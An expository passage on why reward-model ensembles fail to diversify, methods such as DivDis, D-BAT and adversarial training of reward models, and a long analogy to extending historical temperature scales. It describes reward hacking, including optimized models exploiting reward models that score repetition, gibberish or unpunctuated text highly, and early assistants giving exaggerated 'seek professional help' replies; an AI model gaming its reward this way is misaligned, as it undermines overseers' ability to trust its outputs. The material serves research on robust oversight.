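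The preference for simple features can reduce accuracy even on familiar data. In another task, a simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time and several complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature and got about 95 percent of the test cases right. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same kind of network learned the complex features and made no mistakes. Ensembles of independently trained networks had the same problem because every member ignored the complex features.

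Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained 32 networks with different seeds on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label. They then tested the networks on collages in which only one of the four images was still informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each test, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
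|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 networks, gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| One network, trained with only that image informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 networks relied on the digit alone when they differed only in their seeds. If the digit were misleading, they would all be wrong together, and a developer who looked for disagreement would find none.

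These collages are an extreme case. A reward model's preference for simple features is probably weaker, because raters sometimes contradict every simple rule, such as "the longer answer is better", and because the model starts from a language model that has already learned many features. Banerjee and colleagues found that identically trained reward models disagree on test questions about chat, safety and reasoning, but this doesn't show that any of them relies on a different feature. Two reward models that both favour long answers can still rank two answers of similar length differently.

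The second row of the table shows the effect of a penalty that Teney and colleagues added to the usual training loss:

λ × Σ (gradient of network i) · (gradient of network j)

The sum runs over all pairs of networks and all training examples. A network's gradient describes how its output changes with each part of the input, so the penalty is large when two networks respond to the same parts. The labels force all the networks to give the same answers at the training examples, but the penalty gives them different slopes there, so their predictions diverge as the input moves away from those examples. Thermometers that agree at zero also diverge at other temperatures if their columns rise at different rates.

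The penalty needs no data beyond the labelled examples, but it appears to be fragile. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on collages with twice the resolution in each direction, the networks again relied only on the digit. Teney and colleagues also state that their method supplies candidates but doesn't choose between them. In one of their datasets, photographs of people climbing always show rock in training and may show ice in testing. The training labels could equally name the activity or the place, so a developer needs other information to know which was meant.

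### How DivDis trains its heads

DivDis, the diversify-and-disambiguate method of Lee and colleagues, compares the predictors' answers on unlabelled data instead of their gradients on labelled data. It uses a labelled source dataset and an unlabelled target dataset from the setting where developers plan to use the classifier. In the cow-and-camel example, the source photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the target photographs include all four combinations of animal and ground.

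The predictors are heads on one network, which means that they share every layer except the last. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer sets. L_xent is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, and it makes every head fit the source labels. The other two terms apply only to the target photographs:

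L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

Here ŷᵢ is the answer of head i, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers. It measures how much one head's answers help predict the other's, and is zero when they are statistically independent. L_reg compares how often a head gives each answer with the proportions p(y) that the developer expects, often those in the source labels.

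Suppose there are 100 target photographs, 25 of each combination, and one head has learned to label by the ground, so that grass means "cow". The other head has several options:

| Rule of the other head on target photographs | Agreement with the ground head | L_MI | L_reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reverse of ground | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |

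The reversed head relies on the ground as much as the ground head does, but a method that rewarded only disagreement would select it, because it outputs "camel" whenever the ground head outputs "cow". Each head's output determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as if the heads were identical. The value 0.69 is log 2, the maximum mutual information between two yes-or-no outputs.

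The source labels rule out a reversed head, which would call a cow on grass a camel, only if the network treats source and target photographs alike. If the target photographs came from a different camera, a flexible network could detect the camera, classify source photographs by the ground, and give the opposite answers on target photographs. A head could also use the camera to fit every source label while labelling every target photograph "cow", which is why DivDis needs L_reg.

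Of the four options, only the animal head has no penalty. In a simple two-dimensional version of the problem, both heads first learned similar rules that fit the source labels, and only later came to rely on different inputs.

### Choosing a head

In the second stage, disambiguation, Lee and colleagues rank the target cases by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. They ask a person to label the few cases at the top and keep the head that gets most of them right. In the example, those cases are cows on sand and camels on grass, and one label is enough to choose between the heads.

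Labelling photographs at random also works, but wastes effort on those the heads agree on. If half the target photographs are mismatched, five random labels have a 97 percent chance of including at least one mismatched photograph. If only one in a hundred is mismatched, it takes a hundred labels on average to find one. On the images that combine a digit with a car or truck, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues chose the image by disagreement, compared with about 32 when they chose at random.

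They also derive a number of random labels that is sufficient for picking the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a gap of 0.4 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives 55 labels. Raising the number of heads to 20 increases this only to 84, but narrowing the gap to 0.1 increases it to 877. Extra heads are therefore cheap to sort through as long as one of them is clearly best.

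A person can sometimes choose between heads without any target labels by using a visualization tool to see which part of a source image each head relies on. On the digit-and-photograph images, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

The main test of DivDis uses Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which researchers pasted water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed the 240 training images in which bird and background did not match, so that the background predicted every remaining label. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a classifier handles worst:

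| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble, then choice by labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Adding disambiguation to a plain ensemble gained only 1.2 points, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird, so there was no better network to select using the labels. Thermometer makers would have had the same problem if they had looked for an accurate instrument by testing more mercury ones. DivDis did have one advantage in this comparison, because it trained on unlabelled images with mismatched backgrounds and the plain ensemble did not.

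DivDis also needed few labels. On Waterbirds and on a similar task with celebrity photographs, it did better with four target labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the newly labelled images to the training data, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an already trained network.

DivDis has a smaller advantage on less artificial problems. Lee and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays in which a drain is a sign of a collapsed lung. They measured how well a classifier ranked patients with the condition above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing that drains were the problem.

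On the original celebrity photographs, where a few training images break the correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 percent with or without labels identifying the groups during tuning. An older method reached 81.1 percent when tuned with those labels and 40.6 percent without them.

### When rewarding disagreement works

The table of cow-and-camel heads suggests that rewarding disagreement should fail, yet Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do exactly that with some success. Their method, D-BAT, trains one network in the usual way and then trains a separate one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it on unlabelled cases. For each unlabelled photograph, the second network's penalty is

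−log( p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each answer. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty is about 0.2.

An ordinary network trained on handwritten digits whose colour matched their class had an accuracy of 12.3 percent when the colours were random, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2 percent. But on images of household objects in several visual styles, D-BAT improved a single network only from 50.4 to 51.1 percent, which is within the margin of error.

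Whether disagreement is enough depends on the unlabelled photographs. Suppose they are all mismatched, with 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. An animal head then disagrees with a ground head on every photograph, so D-BAT favours the animal head. But each head's prediction also determines the other's, which raises their mutual information to 0.69, so DivDis penalizes the animal head, which is the head that DivDis is meant to find.

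Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, quantified this dependence with what they call the spurious ratio. It is the share of unlabelled cases on which the misleading rule gives the right answer, so it is 0 when all the photographs are mismatched and 0.5 when half of them are. In a two-dimensional task, they prove that D-BAT learns the true rule at a ratio of 0 and the exact reverse of the misleading rule at 0.5. A version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another learns the true rule at 0.5 and a compromise between the two rules at 0.

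Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained larger networks on digits joined to photographs. Each method did best at its own ratio and lost up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. When the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance because the unlabelled images no longer contained any case on which the rules differed. Tuning the penalty's strength or adding heads did not make up for the wrong ratio.

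To calculate the spurious ratio, a developer would need the true labels of the unlabelled cases and a list of the misleading features, and a developer who had both would have little need for the method. Real ratios are also unlikely to be exactly 0 or 0.5. For example, good answers to difficult questions are often longer. If length picked out the better answer in 70 percent of unlabelled pairs, a reward model that judged quality perfectly would share some information with one that judged only length, and DivDis would slightly penalize the accurate model for that overlap.

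### Why difference alone is not enough

The animal head in the cow-and-camel example has no penalty, but other heads could also have none. One could label the target photographs by the time of day, if that were unrelated to the ground. Another could give each target photograph an arbitrary answer, provided that it fitted the source labels and gave both answers equally often.

Twenty unlabelled photographs allow more than a million different sets of answers, and a sufficiently flexible network can give any of them while still classifying the source data perfectly. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled cases, there can be 2n − 1 predictors that all fit the source labels but do no better than guessing on the unlabelled cases, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those cases. With 20 photographs, there can be 39 such predictors.

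In practice DivDis and D-BAT do better than this, apparently because training finds, among all the rules that would satisfy the penalties, one that the network's architecture and pretraining make easy to learn. Simplicity bias, which caused the original problem, is therefore also much of the reason these methods work. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as looking for the best rule among the several simplest, and warn that a poor choice of unlabelled data can add another shortcut. If telling labelled from unlabelled images is easier than learning a new feature, the second network can do that instead.

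This reliance on the network makes accuracy sensitive to the choice of architecture and pretraining. When Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with many combinations of the two, switching from the best combination to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No single combination was best on both of their datasets. On fully correlated Waterbirds, the second-best choice for DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4 percent with two heads and 48.4 percent with five. These accuracies are for the best head in each set, so the low scores mean that the right head was missing.

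The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2 percent and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, scored 56.7 percent. With the other set, the fully connected network scored 55.4 percent and the convolutional network scored 77.0 percent. The researchers constructed the two sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

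### Diversified reward models

A reward model comparing two responses also chooses between two labels, so the DivDis objective could in principle train several reward-model heads. The source data would be pairs that raters had judged, and the target data would be unjudged pairs, perhaps ones that a language model produced while being optimized. Unlike the target photographs in the image experiments, those pairs would keep changing as the language model changed.

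Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, apply the disambiguation stage to reward models without the diversification stage. Their method, HyRe, puts 100 heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which adds only 0.03 percent to its size. No term in the loss makes the heads differ. Instead, each head's output includes a fixed random contribution that training never changes, and this keeps the heads from becoming identical. A user then supplies a few preferences, and each head receives a weight

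wₖ ∝ exp(−errors of head k on those preferences)

HyRe keeps every head in a weighted average, while DivDis selects only one. With five preferences, a head that predicts all five correctly has about 20 times the weight of one that gets three wrong.

The researchers report a 20 percent improvement in accuracy across 32 tasks of matching particular users' preferences. In a test with conflicting preferences, a plain average of the heads correctly judged which response was more harmless 50.9 percent of the time. Reweighting the heads raised this to 57.7 percent, but a reward model that they trained specifically on such judgements reached 73.3 percent. Reweighting cannot recover a preference that no combination of the heads represents, which is also why disambiguation barely helped the plain ensemble on Waterbirds.

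Some evidence also suggests that disagreement is a poor guide to which cases to label when the reward models haven't been made to rely on different features. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of language reward models on resampled data and asked for labels where its members disagreed most. This did no better than choosing cases at random, whereas labeling the cases with the most disagreement reduced the labels DivDis needed from about 32 to one. A possible explanation is that the ensemble's members relied on similar features and so disagreed mainly about close calls, where labels provide little information about which features matter.

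In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used diversification to derive two candidate goals for reinforcement learning agents from unlabelled levels of a video game.

### Ready-made and manufactured differences

Air, alcohol and metals already expanded differently when heated, so thermometer makers did not have to create differences between their instruments. Because nobody had designed these differences, the size of the gap between alcohol and mercury readings was informative, and so was the close agreement between air and hydrogen.

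The heads of a DivDis network disagree because they are trained to. If both answers are equally common and the heads are fully independent, they agree on half of the target cases, however clear those cases are. The overall rate of disagreement therefore doesn't measure how much the labels leave uncertain. The specific cases where the heads disagree are still useful, because a person can label them to choose between the heads.

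A mercury thermometer also uses the same liquid in every bath, whereas the feature a DivDis head relies on can depend on the unlabelled data. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images that show one handwritten digit above another. The training set contains only zeros above zeros, labelled "zero", and ones above ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of either zero would also be enough to classify every image, as would hundreds of other fragments.

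If the unlabelled images show a zero above a one and a one above a zero, the top and bottom digits differ, so they are the useful candidate features. If the unlabelled images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the candidates are the left and right halves. The labelled images are the same in both cases. Armstrong concludes that the unlabelled data determine which features vary separately and which vary together.

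A method such as DivDis can train reward models to separate quality from length only if the unlabelled pairs include long bad answers or short good ones. If two features always occur together in the unlabelled data, the method cannot train different heads to rely on different ones, even if a later language model produces one without the other. Alcohol and mercury thermometers, by contrast, would have disagreed at 50 °C even if no one had compared them at that temperature.

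Developers could instead imitate the thermometer makers and start from models that already differ. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each predictor a different architecture and a different kind of pretraining. Deeper differences may help in reward models too. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reducing reward hacking, describes an earlier comparison of two kinds of ensemble that need little compute. In that comparison, reward models with separate small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than those that differed only in a final linear layer.

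*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an approach closer to combining thermometers filled with different ready-made substances. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems, with a reward that averaged the judgements of models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy began to fall while the average reward kept rising.

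One of the four judges was the model under training, and the others were small by current standards, so a developer could assemble a better ensemble. Still, the result shows that different origins, which worked well for thermometer makers, can be insufficient for judges under optimization. Afrin and Shihab also argue that, for ensembles in general, using different seeds or models does not guarantee that the members will make different errors under optimization.

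## Extending a scale through regions where old and new instruments overlap

Mercury boils at about 675 °F, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln, so a mercury thermometer can't measure a kiln however carefully its maker marked it. A developer faces a similar problem when a language model writes responses unlike any that raters have judged. Reward models built on different features may disagree about those responses, but the disagreement doesn't show what the right score is, so someone has to extend the existing scale to cover them.

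NYU's notes on the third chapter of *Inventing Temperature* give Chang's two criteria for extending a measurement scale. The first, conformity, requires the new standard to respect any meaning the concept already has in the new range. Potters could see that a white-hot kiln was hotter than a red-hot one, so any kiln thermometer had to read higher at white heat. Conformity often settles little more than the order of the readings. The second criterion, overlap, ties the new numbers to the old ones by requiring the old and new instruments to give consistent readings wherever both work.

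Chang also distinguishes five strategies:

| Strategy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected scale | Degrees of clay shrinkage with no link to ordinary degrees | Nobody can convert a reading |
| Patch | A third instrument that overlaps with both scales | Errors in the third instrument pass into the new scale |
| Whole-range standard | Alcohol for the cold, platinum for the heat | Alcohol agrees poorly with mercury and air, and platinum eventually melts |
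| Extrapolated law ("leapfrogging") | Assuming that a metal expands in a furnace as it does in warm water | The law may not hold in the furnace |
| Theoretical unification | A theory that justifies every instrument, such as William Thomson's of absolute temperature | Someone has to establish the theory first |

### Wedgwood's silver bridge

Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, began with a temperature scale that was not connected to those of older instruments, and connected it later. Clay shrinks permanently when fired, and Wedgwood considered this shrinkage a more accurate measure of heat than the clay's colour, according to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023). An unfired piece of clay fitted the wide end of a tapering gauge, which marked zero, and slid further in after it had shrunk in firing. According to Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* (1975), the gauge's channel narrowed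 from 0.5 to 0.3 inch over 240 divisions, so one Wedgwood degree (°W) stood for about 1/1200 of an inch of shrinkage.

The scale began at red heat, where mercury thermometers had long since failed, so the two had no overlap. In 1784 Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, described a bridge between them. It was a block of silver in a second tapering gauge, which measured how far the silver expanded. The calculation went as follows:

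1. In spring water at 50 °F, the silver stood at 0.
2. In boiling water, at 212 °F, it stood at 8. One silver division was therefore worth 162 / 8 = 20.25 °F.
3. Beside boiling mercury, which Wedgwood took to be at 600 °F, it stood at 27.5. That gave 550 / 27.5 = 20 °F, the value he adopted.
4. In an oven at low red heat, the silver stood at 66 and the clay pieces at 2.25 °W. The temperature was 50 + 66 × 20 = 1370 °F.
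5. In a hotter oven, the silver stood at 92 and the clay at 6.25 °W. The temperature was 50 + 92 × 20 = 1890 °F.

Four clay degrees thus covered 520 °F, or 130 °F each, and extending the line down to 0 °W gave 1077.5 °F:

F = 1077.5 + 130 W

Silver melted at 28 °W on Wedgwood's scale, which converts to about 4717 °F, whereas the modern value is 1763 °F. His small air furnace reached 160 °W, which converts to 21,877 °F, roughly twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

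### How the error grew

The two matching points lay four degrees apart on the clay scale, a difference in shrinkage of about 1/300 of an inch. Wedgwood extended the line through them to 240 °W. If the temperature at the upper point was wrong by e, and the lower point was right, the error at a reading of W is

e × (W − 2.25) / 4

The table shows how much a small mistake at the upper point would shift each temperature. One column assumes the silver was off by one division, and the other assumes the clay should have read 7.25 °W instead of 6.25.

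| Clay reading | Wedgwood's temperature | Shift from one silver division | Shift from one clay degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 °W (upper matching point) | 1,890 °F | 20 °F | 104 °F |
| 28 °W (silver melts) | 4,717 °F | 129 °F | 669 °F |
| 130 °W (cast iron melts) | 17,977 °F | 639 °F | 3,321 °F |
| 240 °W (end of scale) | 32,277 °F | 1,189 °F | 6,181 °F |

The silver block was still solid at the upper point, so the oven must have been below silver's melting point of 1763 °F. Wedgwood's figure of 1890 °F was therefore at least 127 °F too high, an error of more than one silver division. If the lower point was right, this error alone would add more than 800 °F to his figure for the melting point of silver.

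Chaldecott identifies several causes. Silver expands more per degree at high temperatures than at low ones. Clay keeps shrinking while it stays hot, and the pieces spent hours in the oven. Wedgwood also used the wrong boiling point for mercury. The correct value, 675 °F, would have made a silver division worth 22.7 °F in step 3, compared with the 20.25 °F he got from boiling water. The two checks agreed closely, which reassured Wedgwood, only because of this error. But correcting the boiling point alone would have made the result worse, raising the calculated melting point of silver to about 5350 °F.

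The largest problem was probably the assumption that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature. Chaldecott puts full red heat, where the scale starts, at about 600 °C (1100 °F). Using modern melting points, one clay degree equals between 20 and 30 °F from red heat to the melting point of silver, but less than 4 °F from there to the melting point of cast iron. No straight line could fit both ranges, even if the two points used to match the scales were exact.

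A later conversion shows the same difficulty. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a French chemist, compared the clay with a platinum pyrometer and in 1810 proposed

F = 517 + 62.5 W

Guyton also adopted Robert Kennedy's reading of 22 °W for melting silver, which converted to 1892 °F, much closer to the true melting point. But the new conversion violated conformity at the bottom of the scale. It put red heat at 517 °F, which is too low, since lead melts at 621 °F without glowing. At the top, it still put cast iron's melting point above 8,600 °F, about four times the modern figure.

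Checking for conformity could have exposed another mistake without any thermometer. Wedgwood's published scale had copper melting at 27 °W and silver at 28, but copper's melting point is over 200 °F higher than silver's. Anyone who heated the two metals in one furnace could have seen which melted first. Wedgwood's own trials had given 32 or 33 °W for copper, but he published the value obtained with the assay master at the London Mint.

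### Pouillet's ring

Wedgwood looked for a second bridge that worked on a different principle. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had measured heat by the amount of ice a hot body melted, and Wedgwood built a version of their apparatus in earthenware. The meltwater refroze inside it, and he gave up. The French memoir had warned that the ice must not be colder than its melting point, but Chaldecott found that the English abstract Wedgwood had read omitted the warning.

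Claude Pouillet had more success at low temperatures. Mercury thermometers don't work below mercury's freezing point, although Johann Gmelin had trusted one in Siberia when it read −120 °F. In 1837 Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a pair of joined metals, here bismuth and copper, that produces a current when the joints differ in temperature. The two agreed down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice. Pouillet then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of that. NYU's notes quote Chang calling the result a "consistent ring of measurement methods".

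Pouillet had two advantages over Wedgwood. His instruments relied on air, alcohol and an electric current, which have little in common physically, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the others. The paste, at roughly −78 °C, was also colder than freezing mercury, so the temperature he wanted to measure lay between two points where he had already compared the instruments. A one-degree error at the paste would shift a straight-line reading near −40 °C by only about half a degree, whereas the same error in Wedgwood's upper point became 32 degrees at the melting point of cast iron.

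Although the instruments agreed, Pouillet's value for the freezing point of mercury was nearly two degrees off the modern value of about −38.8 °C. That error was several times the spread among the alcohol thermometers.

At high temperatures the later methods converged too. Chaldecott lists silver's melting point as 1830 °F from James Prinsep's alloys in 1827, 1873 °F from John Daniell's expanding platinum in 1830, and 1832 °F from Pouillet's thermocouple in 1836. Prinsep's and Pouillet's figures are the closest, but both depended on air thermometers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged that the rivals of Wedgwood's scale were each as poorly established as his, and were strong mainly because they agreed with one another.

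Every extension also relies on an assumption that the overlap cannot check. *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) describes an extra inductive step, in which experimenters assume that a new instrument with no appreciable systematic error in the shared range will also have none in the range that only it reaches. Pouillet relied on this assumption much less than Wedgwood did. It can fail because some errors depend on scale, as the shrinkage of clay did.

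### New labels, and pairs that connect them to old ones

Developers usually extend a reward model to new responses by sampling from the current language model, having raters compare the samples, and retraining the reward model on the old and new labels together. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* notes that Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022.

Which pairs the raters see matters as much as how many. Suppose P and Q are old responses to a prompt, and S and T are new ones. Raters choose P over Q 73 percent of the time, and S over T equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, P scores 1 above Q and S scores 1 above T. But nothing connects the two pairs:

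| | P | Q | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fits equally well | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Fits equally well | 1 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

This scale is disconnected, like clay degrees before the silver block. A network will still score S and T relative to P, but those scores come from how the network generalizes, not from any rater. Comparing T with P joins the scales. If raters choose T over P 73 percent of the time, T must score 2 and S must score 3.

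A baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) allows for links between the current agent's behaviour and that of a trusted reference agent, although the paper presents them as a way to make a comparison of methods fairer. Each round, the baseline samples up to 200 sequences of behaviour from the current agent and adds others from the reference agent. It then requests labels for the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions vary most, which can include pairs with one sequence from each agent.

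Linking in small steps lets a consistent bias build up, even though random errors partly cancel over a chain of comparisons. Suppose raters slightly favour a confident tone, and each round of training makes the responses a little more confident without changing their quality. With a bias of 0.1 per round, raters would choose the newer response 52.5 percent of the time instead of 50, which is hard to notice. After 20 rounds the biases add up to 2, and the reward model would predict that raters choose the latest response over the first 88 percent of the time.

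### Weekly retraining in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early and detailed account of the loop. The researchers first measured how quickly a reward model went wrong without being extended. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized language models against only one of them. The two reward models gave closely matching scores early in training, but beyond roughly 150,000 training samples, the one used for optimization gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models agreed with each other more closely than smaller ones did.

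Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of labelled responses with high scores. To address this, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best current language model, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and language models on the combined data, repeating the process roughly every week. Optimization tends to make a language model's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

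Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original data. The updated models also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran another comparison that held both fixed, and it supported the same conclusion. But crowdworkers' ratings of the updated models did not match the reward models' predictions.

New labels help only in the direction people collect them. To find out how their models could go wrong, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke harmful answers and pick the *more* harmful of two. The labels therefore covered bad answers thoroughly but gave little information about what makes an excellent answer to a sensitive question. Optimization then pushed the language model to the upper edge of the harmlessness data, and early versions responded to almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice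 to seek professional help. Wedgwood's scale also went wrong beyond its last matching point.

### Getting more from each label

Collecting labels every week is slow and expensive, so later work tries to use fewer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports that the original 2017 version of RLHF already used disagreement to choose what to label, sampling the comparisons on which an ensemble's members disagreed most.

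Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested a modern form on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects every label on responses from the original model.
- Periodic training starts afresh after every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest model.
- Online training adjusts the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels.
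- Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of small heads to the online reward model, and uses their uncertainty to select which responses to compare.

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Part of the gain came from other changes, including a small constant added to the training signal to stop online training from collapsing, so disagreement alone does not account for the full tenfold saving.

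The labels came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final results. The experiment is therefore a good test of how quickly a small model can learn a fixed standard, but not of what happens when the standard fails, because the simulated rater's preferences are correct by definition, however strange the responses become. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number they used, so they are extrapolating far beyond their data, as Wedgwood did.

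Other methods reuse the labels that developers already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the language model changes, weighting each old example by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the old one was. If a kind of response made up 1 percent of the old samples and makes up 20 percent of the new ones, its examples count about 20 times as much. The method significantly improved results in summarization and chatbot training. But it works only where the old and new samples overlap, because a kind of response that never occurred in the old samples has no label to reweight.

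The order of the steps also matters. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that scores written critiques can become miscalibrated as the critiques change during training, so the method updates it at the start of each round, before using its scores. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the policy and reward models together to keep up with changes during training.

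### Searching for the responses that divide reward models

Waiting for optimization to reach a reward model's weak points is inefficient if a developer can search for them directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It maximizes

R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y)

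as long as R₁, the score from the model under attack, stays above that model's average for ordinary responses to the prompt. The researchers first put both reward models on a common scale. They set λ well above 1, because a search for the largest gap alone might find responses that both models like and merely like to different degrees. With equal weights, the success rate on a strict test fell from 93 to 16 percent.

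The search found faults in some of the best reward models of the time. People judged the attack successful in 100 percent of cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent for one with 70 billion and 79 percent for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text with no punctuation. These are failures of conformity, and people can recognize them without a refined measure of quality.

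Bukharin and colleagues also measured how the gap between two reward models correlated with response quality. The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among the responses that the search produced. This may help explain why Gleave and Irving gained nothing in 2022 by labelling the cases on which their ensemble disagreed most. If those were mostly ordinary responses, the disagreement would have been largely noise.

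The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although their best performance rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

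No person labelled the added pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if the second reward model scores it very low, which is reasonable for gibberish. But an excellent, unusual answer that the first model scored high and the second scored very low would also be labelled bad, and training on that label would replace a correct score with a wrong one. The procedure also doesn't show which of two unfamiliar good responses is better. It closes gaps in the existing scale, whereas the weekly labels of Bai and colleagues extended the scale upwards. It also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

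### When the judge is out of range

Relabelling differs from Wedgwood's patch because the silver block had to work only between the mercury and clay scales, while human raters have to judge every response from the first round to the last. In Chang's terms, the raters are a whole-range standard, and they are useful only for responses they can judge.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that their final reward model's agreement with crowdworkers fell from 74 percent on comparisons from their earliest models to 70 percent on an intermediate set and 67 percent on comparisons from the most optimized models. They interpret the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The figures don't show whether the reward model made more mistakes or the crowdworkers became less consistent. On one sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the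 crowdworkers did.

Automated judges do not remove the difficulty. People judged 83 percent of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model successful, compared with 71 percent for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24 percent for Llama 405B. The automated figures are lower partly because of a stricter rule, which required those judges to prefer the same response whichever order the two were shown in. But Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may fool these judges too.

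Raters who cannot reliably judge the answers can do more harm than adding noise. Suppose one of two long proofs contains a subtle error, which raters notice in 20 percent of such pairs. If they otherwise guess, they choose the correct proof 60 percent of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.4 in its favour, which is too small but has the right sign. If the flawed proof reads more smoothly, and raters who miss the error prefer it 70 percent of the time, they choose the correct proof only 44 percent of the time. The model then learns a gap of about −0.24, and more labels only make the wrong sign more certain. Wedgwood's silver block would have melted at 1763 °F and ended his experiment, but a rater who cannot follow either proof can still choose one, and the resulting label is indistinguishable from the others.

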